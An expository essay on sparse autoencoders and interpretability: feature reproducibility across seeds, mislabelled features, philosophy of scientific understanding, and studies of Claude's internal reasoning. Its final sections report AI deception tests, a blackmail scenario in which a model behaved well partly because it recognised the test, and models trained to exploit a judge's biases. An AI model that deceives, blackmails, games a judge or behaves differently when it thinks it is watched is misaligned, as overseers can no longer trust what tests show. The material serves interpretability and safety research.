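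If dictionary size works like a microscope's magnification, two dictionaries of the same size should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same network with the same text in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one to maximise their average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of entries were shared, compared with 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B.

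In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated that an entry in one SAE's dictionary had a match, on average, in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries.

| Study | Network | Entries per dictionary | Rule for "same" | Average share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues, different sizes | GPT-2 Small | 1,536 and 768 | Decoder similarity above 0.7 | 57% |
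| Leask and colleagues, same size | GPT-2 Small | Several sizes | Decoder similarity above 0.7 | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Same partner twice, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same partner twice, both similarities at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder similarity at least 0.7 | 75% |

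The matching rule explains only part of this range. Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one pairing gave almost the same result as taking each entry's best match. The threshold probably matters more. When the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner, the average similarity was 0.72, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the count noticeably. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold reduced the share of stable entries in every type of SAE they compared, but didn't change how the types ranked.

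The type of SAE also affects agreement. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs used a penalty on the size of the active entries, while the main results of the other two studies come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. They also found that agreement fell with larger dictionaries and with more active entries at once, and rose with longer training.

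Training more dictionaries keeps producing new entries. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in each one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these entries were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a test where 1 is perfect. The entry paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different description.

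SAEs trained from different random starting points may learn different features partly because training changes them so little. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions stay close to their initial values while the reconstruction error falls, and suggest that small adjustments may be enough to reconstruct activations well. Two SAEs could then do so with different features, without either having found the network's own units.

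### Unstable entries in stable subspaces

Entries that fail to reappear are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. In their main experiment, 52 per cent of entries were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 per cent.

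Removing the stable entries damaged both the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable entries were active less often, but the larger number removed more than made up for that difference in activity. Unstable entries also tended to detect superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable entries.

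Although the unstable entries pointed in different directions in each dictionary, together they covered nearly the same subspace. In the circle of months, for example, one dictionary might have entries pointing towards January, May and September, and another might have entries pointing towards March, July and November. Each entry is 60 degrees from the nearest entry in the other dictionary, a similarity of 0.5, so none match at 0.7. Yet either set can describe every point in the circle's plane.

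Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and their entries reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that every unstable entry in a language model arises this way.

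Whether features recur therefore depends on what a feature is. If a feature is a dictionary entry, many are specific to one training run. Joshi and colleagues instead propose that a feature is a subspace, and by that definition some of the same runs count as evidence of recurrence.

### Good descriptions of untrained networks

Recurring directions are more informative than descriptions that people find convincing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models that had random weights and so had learned nothing about language.

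They compared how well automatic descriptions fitted 100 randomly chosen entries from each dictionary, rather than matching individual entries. A language model described each entry from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was larger in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

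The high scores could come from the first step of a language model, which normally converts each token into a fixed vector. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced these vectors with fresh random numbers at every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to about chance. In an ordinary random network, the token "coffee" always starts as the same vector, and the random layers can preserve enough of it for an SAE to have a "coffee" entry. The description of that entry would be accurate even though the network had learned nothing about coffee.

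A simple measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, entries in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks they mostly remained tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that SAEs have found something the network learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

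Gerasimov and colleagues' test separates the two cases more clearly. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries were stable across seeds, although many still had high-scoring descriptions. Checking whether entries recur can therefore detect a failure that description scores miss.

### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Descriptions can also mislead in trained networks. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. One entry in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as described. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

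An entry in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about people at a funeral lowering something. The model continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the entry, it used words such as "casket". Similarly, an entry labelled as being about Morocco was active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

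In these cases the intervention helped to correct the label. The "coff" entry responded to a consistent pattern and had a matching effect on the output, so it may be a good unit, but its label misdescribed its content. A researcher who searched for recurring features by label would wrongly match it with two entries in layers 6 and 19 that had the same label but were active on different words and had different effects.

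Labels were not much better at distinguishing entries within a layer. Layer 18 had five entries with labels about coffee, café culture or drinks such as wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose a set of ten terms to fit each label and measured how active all five entries were on each set. The entry with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets.

Ronge and colleagues show that two entries can share a label without being the same feature, and that when a topic is split into several entries, the entries may not all have distinct meanings. They selected their examples, so the study cannot show how often labels are wrong.

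### The same features in different networks

The searches so far have compared dictionaries for a single network. Universality is the stronger idea that different networks develop the same features. Ronge and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all models converge on the same basic units, from a weak version, in which models with similar tasks, training data and designs develop similar features.

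To test universality, researchers can compare when entries from different networks are active on the same texts. They cannot compare the entries' directions directly, because the first number in one network's activations has no special connection to the first number in another's. Within GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that the two methods usually give similar results, at least for fairly similar entries.

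There is some evidence for weak universality. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures. The layer-18 coffee entry in Llama also resembles features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet that were active on the same topic in several languages. But Ronge and colleagues assumed weak universality when they used Llama to examine Anthropic's claims, so their study does not test it independently.

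Small networks provide clearer evidence because researchers understand them better. Networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn to represent numbers as points on circles, but some combine these representations by the "clock" method and others by the "pizza" method. Networks that develop the same features may therefore use them differently. This counts against the strong version of universality, unless one describes both methods abstractly enough to treat them as the same.

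### Methods that give more consistent results

Some of the disagreement comes from the way SAEs work, so better methods can reduce it. An ordinary SAE computes its code for an activation in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation to find a good sparse code. Their method recovered the true directions and codes almost perfectly on 16 kinds of artificial data.

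In four tests on vision and language models, the method raised agreement across random seeds by 17.6 per cent for directions and 35.9 per cent for codes, compared with the average of six SAE methods. This comparison does not show how much it improves on the best of the six.

Two dictionaries may contain nearly the same directions but encode the same text with different entries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore requires that, with unlimited data, independent training runs produce approximately the same codes as well as directions, apart from the order and sign of the entries.

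Gerasimov and colleagues improved consistency by collecting entries from many dictionaries, removing duplicates and starting new SAEs from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Choosing a different type of SAE can also improve consistency, but may make reconstruction less accurate. In one comparison, 81 per cent of entries were stable in a penalty-based SAE, against 52 per cent in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active entries. However, the penalty-based SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance in activations, while the TopK SAE explained 89 per cent.

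*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure agreement between training runs. This would make results easier to reproduce, but a more consistent method is not necessarily more accurate. A researcher who always reported a model's individual neurons as its features would get the same list every time, but most of the neurons would still be polysemantic.

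### Agreement without real units

Two searches can find the same features because they share a method. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed. An earlier study had matched entries between neighbouring layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

Korznikov and colleagues' experiments suggest how this could happen. Their SAEs performed well even when each decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random initial value. If two directions each have a similarity of exactly 0.8 to the same initial value, and otherwise change in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is about 0.64. This is below the threshold used for GPT-2 but well above the 0.4 used for Gemma. It would not be evidence of any common structure in the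 activations.

Using different seeds removes this problem, but it doesn't remove the effects of a shared sparsity penalty. If the penalty favours a single "blegg" feature over separate "blue" and "egg" features, it will do so in every run. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors similarly depend on the chosen list of emotions, because each vector is measured against the average of the whole list. A fairer test of the "blissful" vector would therefore change the list as well as the stories.

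Searches can also agree because many networks learn from similar text, with the same common words and combinations of topics. If film reviews in every collection are mostly positive, several networks might yield the same entry for "positive film review", even if none of them uses that combination as a single unit. To test for this, researchers could train networks on texts in which sentiment and topic vary independently and see whether the combined entry disappears.

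### Real units without agreement

A unit can also be real and still fail to reappear. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The best type of SAE recovered 43 per cent of them, and three other types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. The rare features were just as real, since the researchers had built them into the data. A feature that a method usually misses will not recur reliably, so its absence from a second dictionary is weak evidence that it isn't real.

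A mechanism can be real without recurring in other networks. A network might have memorised one person's date of birth, or learned a shortcut that no other network uses. If changing the weights involved has the predicted effect on new prompts, the mechanism is real in that network. Researchers should still expect to find it again when they examine the same network with another method that is sensitive enough.

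Some findings, such as how localised causal effects are, may survive a change of dictionary even when particular entries do not recur. *PhysSAE* (2026) examined neural networks trained to solve equations from physics. Dictionaries trained on the same network from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35 after matching, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable across networks trained from different seeds.

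### What kind of grouping the evidence supports

The evidence counts most strongly against the view that dictionary entries in general are natural kinds in the essentialist sense, each defined by an underlying property that all its instances share. Too many entries change with the dictionary's size or the random seed. The network's own mechanisms may still have essential properties that SAEs fail to isolate.

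Slater's account, which requires only a stable cluster of properties, fits the stable entries best. These entries reappear across most seeds, tend to have more general descriptions than unstable entries, and contribute more to the network's predictions. Boyd's account also requires a mechanism that keeps the properties together. Stability collapses in a GPT-2 with random weights, which suggests that training produces the cluster but does not identify the weights that sustain it.

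Craver's view that human convention helps draw the boundaries also gains support, because researchers choose the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the threshold for "same", and each choice can change how many features they count. But convention does not determine everything, since researchers who applied the same choices to a trained and a random GPT-2 got very different amounts of agreement.

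## What would count as understanding

Researchers may find the same feature in every dictionary and still be unable to say how a network produces its answers. Philosophers of science disagree about what else researchers would need to claim they understand the network. Some require a true explanation. Others ask whether scientists can reason with a theory, and some argue that a theory can provide understanding even if parts of it are false.

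### Truth, use and helpful falsehoods

In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that understanding something scientifically means grasping a correct explanation of it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe grasping part of a system as using it to draw inferences, make decisions or complete further tasks. A student who has memorised "the two-neuron network adds a and b first", but cannot say what would happen if someone changed that sum, has not grasped the explanation. On Strevens's account, a chemist who reasoned fluently about phlogiston did not understand burning, because phlogiston does not exist.

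A true explanation has to refer to parts and processes that the network really has, but researchers do not need to define "feature" first. For example, whether the modular-addition network represents numbers as points on circles does not depend on what the word means. But nobody can judge the claim that a "Texas feature" caused an answer until someone has said which internal state the phrase refers to.

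Henk de Regt gives more weight to whether scientists can use a theory. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory, and the explanation fits the evidence and is internally consistent. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that scientists can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. Anyone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can work out that heating it in a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends partly on the scientists' skills, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

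By this standard, a complete list of a model's weights provides no understanding, although a computer can calculate every output from it. Researchers need units they can reason with, even if they don't agree on a definition of "feature". A dictionary of 100,000 accurate entries would not help if nobody could tell what followed from any of them.

Catherine Elgin goes further in *True Enough* (2017). Physicists often treat a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but they help physicists see why halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they contribute to understanding by drawing attention to a property that real gases share with the imaginary one. She still requires the whole body of claims to answer to the facts, so not every convenient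 fiction qualifies.

Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists don't plan to remove most of these falsehoods later. Many causal patterns overlap in the world, and people have to ignore some to understand others. Which pattern they look for depends on their interests, as explanatory pluralists also believe.

The modular-addition network shows where these views differ. According to the first account, the MLP multiplied sines and cosines, but the MLP in a similar network turned out to add up the areas of rectangles under a curve. If the original network works the same way, Strevens's view implies that researchers did not yet understand that step. Elgin and Potochnik could reply that the researchers understood what the MLP achieves, but not how.

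On Elgin's and Potochnik's accounts, the units in an explanation don't have to be real divisions in the network. But someone who uses an idealised unit has to know which of its properties to treat as real. A physicist using the ideal gas model, for example, has to remember that it ignores the attraction between molecules, because that attraction is what lets a real gas turn into a liquid.

### The mechanistic standard

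Kästner and Crook apply a standard from the life sciences to neural networks. Biologists explain an organism's behaviour by identifying its working parts and showing how their organised activities produce it. Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to do this for a trained network as a whole. Most work on explainable AI, such as saliency maps, instead concerns particular decisions.

Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah's team. The team found neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their connections back to the input through five layers and about 50,000 weights. In the team's account, detectors for short lines feed into detectors for longer lines and rough curves, which then combine into curve detectors. The team used artificial images to confirm that the neurons responded to curves in general, whatever their colour, not just a few familiar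 curved objects. One of the researchers then built a circuit with the same structure by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. The rebuilt circuit shows that the description is detailed enough to produce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original network works the same way, because different algorithms can produce similar responses. The connections the team traced in the original network partly offset this weakness.

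Understanding of this kind should also help people anticipate mistakes. The image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a weakness that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Knowing about these neurons makes it easy to explain the mistake and predict others like it.

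Kästner and Crook deliberately leave open what the parts of an explanation must be. They call these parts "epistemically relevant elements", a term that covers any robust pattern that maintains the system's behaviour and matters to the investigator's aims. A neuron, a subspace or a whole circuit could qualify, and if no existing concept fits, researchers can invent one. Researchers therefore don't need a settled definition of "feature" at the start. But to test a particular explanation severely, they have to specify its parts, because otherwise no result could count against it.

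### Explanatory virtues

In a second paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend the realist view, ask what makes one explanation of a network better than another. They draw on Bayesian reasoning, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and the tradition of explaining events by general laws. The table lists the main virtues of a good explanation from these sources. In the last column, a local definition only has to hold within a single study.

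| Virtue | What it asks of an explanation | Does judging it require a definition of the units? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Be plausible beforehand and make the evidence more likely than rival explanations do | No, but it requires a list of rivals |
| Accuracy | Match the measurements | No |
| Consistency | Avoid contradicting itself or other accepted results | Only a way to translate between studies |
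| Scope | Cover cases it was not designed for | A local one, to recognise the unit in a new case |
| Simplicity | Use few assumptions and parts | Yes, because the number of parts depends on it |
| Fruitfulness | Lead to new discoveries | No |
| Falsifiability | Rule out some possible results | A local one |
| Being hard to vary | Stop working if someone changes its details | A local one |
| Lawfulness | Appeal to general principles | Yes, if the principles are about features in general |

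Deutsch argues that good explanations are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad, but another god with another grievance would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it also determines which hemisphere has winter and when. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one tiny network, and many of them are easy to vary, since a researcher can swap one for another and still predict every output.

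The virtues can conflict. For "The princess lost", the circuit of six subcomponents was simpler, but the circuit of 150 was more robust. Someone who cares most about simplicity would choose differently from someone who needs a safety guarantee.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are promising because they take many of these virtues into account. Such a proof guarantees that a network has at least a certain accuracy. Running the modular-addition network on every pair of inputs would prove how accurate it is without explaining anything. Someone who knew how the network worked could skip many of these calculations, so a shorter proof is evidence of better understanding.

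### Four practical tests

Researchers can test for understanding without first deciding whether it requires truth, because each of the accounts gives them a reason to ask for predictions. A wrong explanation can easily fit the experiments that suggested it, so a better test is to predict the result of an intervention that was not used to find the explanation. Researchers should record the prediction beforehand and use controls to check that the intervention did not produce the result through a pathway the model does not normally use.

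Researchers should also try to predict failures on new inputs. Predicting correct answers proves little, because someone who knew nothing about the network's internals could predict most of them too. Suppose a researcher thinks a model finds a city's state capital by first identifying the state. If the model wrongly placed El Paso in New Mexico, it should answer "Santa Fe" instead of "Austin". Misplacing El Paso would not lead to that answer in a model that had memorised a capital for each city.

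Agreement between independent methods, such as breeding experiments and microscopy in the case of genes, matters most to people who think understanding requires truth.

Finally, researchers should state an explanation's limits, including which inputs it covers and which steps it takes for granted. An idealised account is of little use without this information. The ideal gas model helps physicists because they know it works badly at high pressures and near the point where a gas becomes a liquid.

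None of these tests requires a general definition of "feature", but each experiment still needs a local one.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

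To find out, they used a replacement model with 30 million dictionary entries, which they call features, in place of the MLP neurons. They compare features to the cells of an organism but admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active entries influence one another and the answer, then removed the less important entries and grouped related ones by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "say a capital" to produce "Austin".

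The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group, left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" group with "California" entries from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

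The swap is good evidence for an intermediate step. The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, and someone who thought the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not have predicted "Sacramento". Some of the other agreement between the graph and the experiments is weaker evidence, because the method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects in earlier layers match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

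The "California" entries used in the swap came from a prompt whose answer is Sacramento, so they might carry some information about the answer as well as the state. A further experiment could test this by putting the same entries into questions about a state's largest city or its governor. If they represent California, the answers should change to Los Angeles and California's governor.

The two-step explanation is also incomplete. The graph contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the longer route through Texas. Describing only the longer route is an idealisation of the kind Potochnik defends, since it picks out one causal pattern and leaves out another. This description predicts which answer a swap should produce, but not how strong the swap has to be. When the researchers inserted places that were not US states, they sometimes needed a stronger swap.

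The replacement model leaves two parts of the computation unexplained. Wherever it fails to reproduce the original activations, the researchers add an error term that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining how the model produced them. If a prompt mentioned both Dallas and Oakland, the model might choose between them largely through attention, and the graph would not explain that choice.

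Another example from the study comes closer to predicting failures. The model's default response seems to be that it cannot answer a question, but recognising a famous name suppresses this response. The model would therefore probably make things up when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked the model to name a paper by a particular author. This is one case, but the explanation suggests many others that researchers could check.

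Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The Dallas example therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an intermediate step, but it doesn't let anyone predict whether the model will do so for an unfamiliar question. It also doesn't guarantee safety, since they warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation.

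### Words a model is disposed to say

A later Anthropic study used a more precise unit. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

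Here h_{ℓ,t} is the activation in layer ℓ at token t, and h_{final,t′} is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second, and 𝔼 averages this over tokens and 1,000 prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the weights that normally turn the final activation into word scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

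The average is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from an effect in one context. Suppose a small change along a direction raises the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three contexts, and changes the score for "Tuesday" by 6, −3 and −3. The averages are 3 and 0, so the direction is generally connected with "spider" but not with "Tuesday".

Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. Their term "J-space" refers to the activations that a small number of the lens's directions, usually 25 at most, can form. Each direction comes with a word, so researchers do not have to read texts to label it. But the lens misses or splits concepts that have no one-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words.

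The researchers tested whether models use these directions to reason as well as to speak. When they asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" components of the activation changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

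They also addressed the kind of doubt that the California swap left open. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the answer "8", swapping it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer directly. Instead, the "spider" swap typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in questions that used a concept in different ways. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if many later steps used the same representation. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the predicted answer only 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. This pattern could help researchers predict failures,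 but Gurnee and colleagues noticed it after looking at the results, so it needs testing on new concepts.

The lens can also show a word that the model isn't using for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it processed the question. It then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks.

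Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use the J-space for flexible reasoning and often bypass it for automatic processing. They admit they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need it, and they suggest defining "automatic" as whatever does not depend on the J-space as one option. Anyone who adopted that definition would make the conclusion impossible to refute, much as Sofia did in the dialogue about interventions. The conclusion is informative only if researchers classify new tasks as flexible or automatic before testing them.

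### A prediction about training

The J-space account also led to an unusual prediction. If models reason silently with words they are disposed to say, changing what a model would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when asked to reflect partway through a task, then tested it without asking it to reflect.

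In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score (0 is fully honest, 1 is fully dishonest) from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In another test, which gave the model hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23. That removal also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10, so this result is less specific to the training.

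The removal experiments are more informative about the J-space account than the improvement alone. The account identifies the directions through which the training should work, and removing them undid most of the improvement in the first test. Without that result, the improvement would not have been strong evidence, because training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest for many reasons.

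### Agreement and blind spots

Some of the supporting evidence does not depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model inputs halfway between two country names and measured its activations directly. About 38 per cent of the way through the layers, the activations began to switch sharply from one country to the other instead of reflecting the mixture. In earlier measurements with the lens, the useful J-space began at about the same depth.

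The two Anthropic studies also agree on some points, although one used a learned dictionary and the other an averaged effect on words. Both found intermediate steps in how models answer factual questions, and evidence that models plan a rhyme before writing the line. In models that other researchers had trained to exploit an automated judge's biases, both found signs that this goal was active even in ordinary conversations. The studies share researchers and the assumption that directions represent concepts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

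Outside checks are still limited. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the findings in detail in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* But they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, so their commentary is not an independent replication.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge many of their explanation's limits. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations, and the lens is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

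These limits matter when people use the lens to look for dangerous behaviour. In a scenario designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did so in 13 when Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words. The lens thus helped show that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But a harmful habit that training had made automatic might never enter the J-space, so a reading with no suspicious words would not show that the model was safe.
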